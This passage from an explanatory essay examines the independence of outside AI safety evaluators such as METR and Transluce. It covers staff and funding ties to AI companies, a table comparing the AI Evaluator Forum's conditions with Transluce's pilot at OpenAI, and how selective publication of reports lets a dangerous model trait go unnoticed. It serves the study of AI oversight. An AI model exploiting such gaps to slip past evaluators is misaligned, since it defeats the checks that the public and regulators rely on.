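Some evaluators disclose such ties. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, personal donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of Transluce's revenue in 2025, and those from OpenAI employees made up 6%. The donations came without conditions, and none of the revenue came from the companies themselves. METR has acknowledged, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

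Bak-Coleman uses a test from METR's own policy and asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment less. He says individual intentions aren't the point, and he asks how people would feel about similar arrangements if the companies were BP and Shell. This is a good argument about public trust, but he doesn't show that any evaluator softened a finding, or how often the evaluators are wrong. A former OpenAI employee may also know better than anyone where OpenAI's tests are weak.

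Researchers could measure shared blind spots directly by planting faults in a set of models and recording which evaluators miss which faults. If two evaluators each missed 30% of the faults, and their misses were independent, they would both miss about 9% of them. If they both missed 25%, the second evaluator would add very little, regardless of who funded it.

The AI Evaluator Forum letter sets out five minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published eight weeks later, gives the terms of one such arrangement.

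| The Forum's condition | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have editorial control, and companies neither own them nor tie payment to findings | Transluce has editorial control and takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Companies bring in several organizations with different views and skills | OpenAI chose four |
| Evaluators can publish their findings, with redactions only for limited reasons and a limited time | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
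| Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including secure funding | Transluce can take disputes to a board safety committee, but OpenAI decides whether to grant further access |
| Evaluators have the access of highly privileged employees | Transluce has six weeks with a handful of models, and does not consider this employee-like access |

Transluce chairs the Forum, so even a leading advocate of these conditions either could not get all of them or chose to begin without them. Transluce has promised to report which requests OpenAI refuses and how the refusals affect its conclusions, and it hopes to have broader access in 2027.

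The Forum has a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which Bak-Coleman (2026) finds full of loopholes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. Its checklist has a question about whether evaluation staff also work for the company they are assessing, but none about whether they recently left it or hope to join it. METR could therefore correctly answer "No" even though one person on its assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic. METR disclosed these talks itself, and its disclosures are Bak-Coleman's source. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests over the previous four years.

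Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That work may still be useful, but the public shouldn't count it as a fully independent opinion.

### Might evaluators compete by being lenient?

When several evaluators want access to the same company, each has a reason to be easy to work with. Some of this competition is healthy, since an evaluator may win access by being quicker or more careful with secrets. But it may also win access by evaluating less thoroughly. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that Apollo generally charges the market rate and refuses payment that depends on the outcome. Transluce is working at OpenAI unpaid. Neither policy fully removes the temptation to be less thorough,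 because evaluators still want future work with the company whether or not they are paid.

If companies can choose which results the public sees, adding evaluators can even make matters worse. Suppose a company asks three independent evaluators to test the dangerous model from the earlier example and publishes only the most favourable report. The trait stays hidden if any one of them misses it, which has a probability of

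1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

With ten evaluators it is 97%. If all three reports had to appear, it would be 2.7%.

There is little evidence about whether evaluators are lenient, and some of the best-known cases suggest they are not. NPR reports that METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research caused alarm and led to calls for regulation. OpenAI also chose METR as an assessor after METR had investigated the Hugging Face incident, so an embarrassing investigation did not end their relationship. But METR is so prominent that a company would attract attention by dropping it, which gives it more protection than a new evaluator has.

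The evidence for leniency mostly shows that there is an opportunity for it. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides what they can see. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix problems before publication. This time is sensible when a report could help hackers, but it also lets a company prepare its response to bad news.

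An evaluator who looked carefully and found nothing may write much the same report as one who barely looked, so published reports alone can't settle the question. Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can, which would make it harder for companies to get away with using overly friendly evaluators. A regulator could also assign some evaluators at random and let companies choose others, then compare how many planted faults each group found.

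### Do more evaluators put the burden of proof in the wrong place?

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction think evaluators do harm even if their work is good. They believe a company should have to prove that its research is safe before continuing. They think evaluators accept that the company may continue until somebody proves that a particular model is dangerous. They argue that adding evaluators makes this arrangement look more respectable and takes money and talent from campaigns for binding laws. They also doubt that an outside evaluation has ever stopped a release.

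The number of evaluators cannot settle this dispute, as the earlier figures show. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and three evaluators find nothing wrong. That chance falls to 0.4% if the evaluators are independent, and to 3.6% if they always agree. Either risk might be acceptable if the danger were a leak of customer data, but neither would be to someone who thinks the danger is extinction. Even with a fourth evaluator, a government would still have to decide how much risk to allow.

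Defenders of evaluation reply that laws on AI already exist and that evaluators helped bring about some of them. They also say that evaluators did not put the burden of proof on the public, since in many countries a new technology is legal until legislators restrict it. Legislators are more willing to require a test if somebody already knows how to carry it out. Defenders compare this with American drug regulation. The United States had weaker rules for decades before it required manufacturers, in 1962, to prove that a new drug worked.

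These replies address whether evaluators obstruct regulation more convincingly than whether regulation has shifted the burden of proof. Auditors under the Illinois law, for example, will check whether a company has complied with the law, including its duty to publish a safety framework, but not whether its models are safe. The critics might say that campaigners would have won stricter regulation if they had put less effort into evaluation, but the critics offer no evidence for this.

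A stricter law would probably need evaluators as well. If companies had to prove their models were safe, an outside group would have to check the proof, and regulators would still want a second group that did not make the same mistakes as the first.
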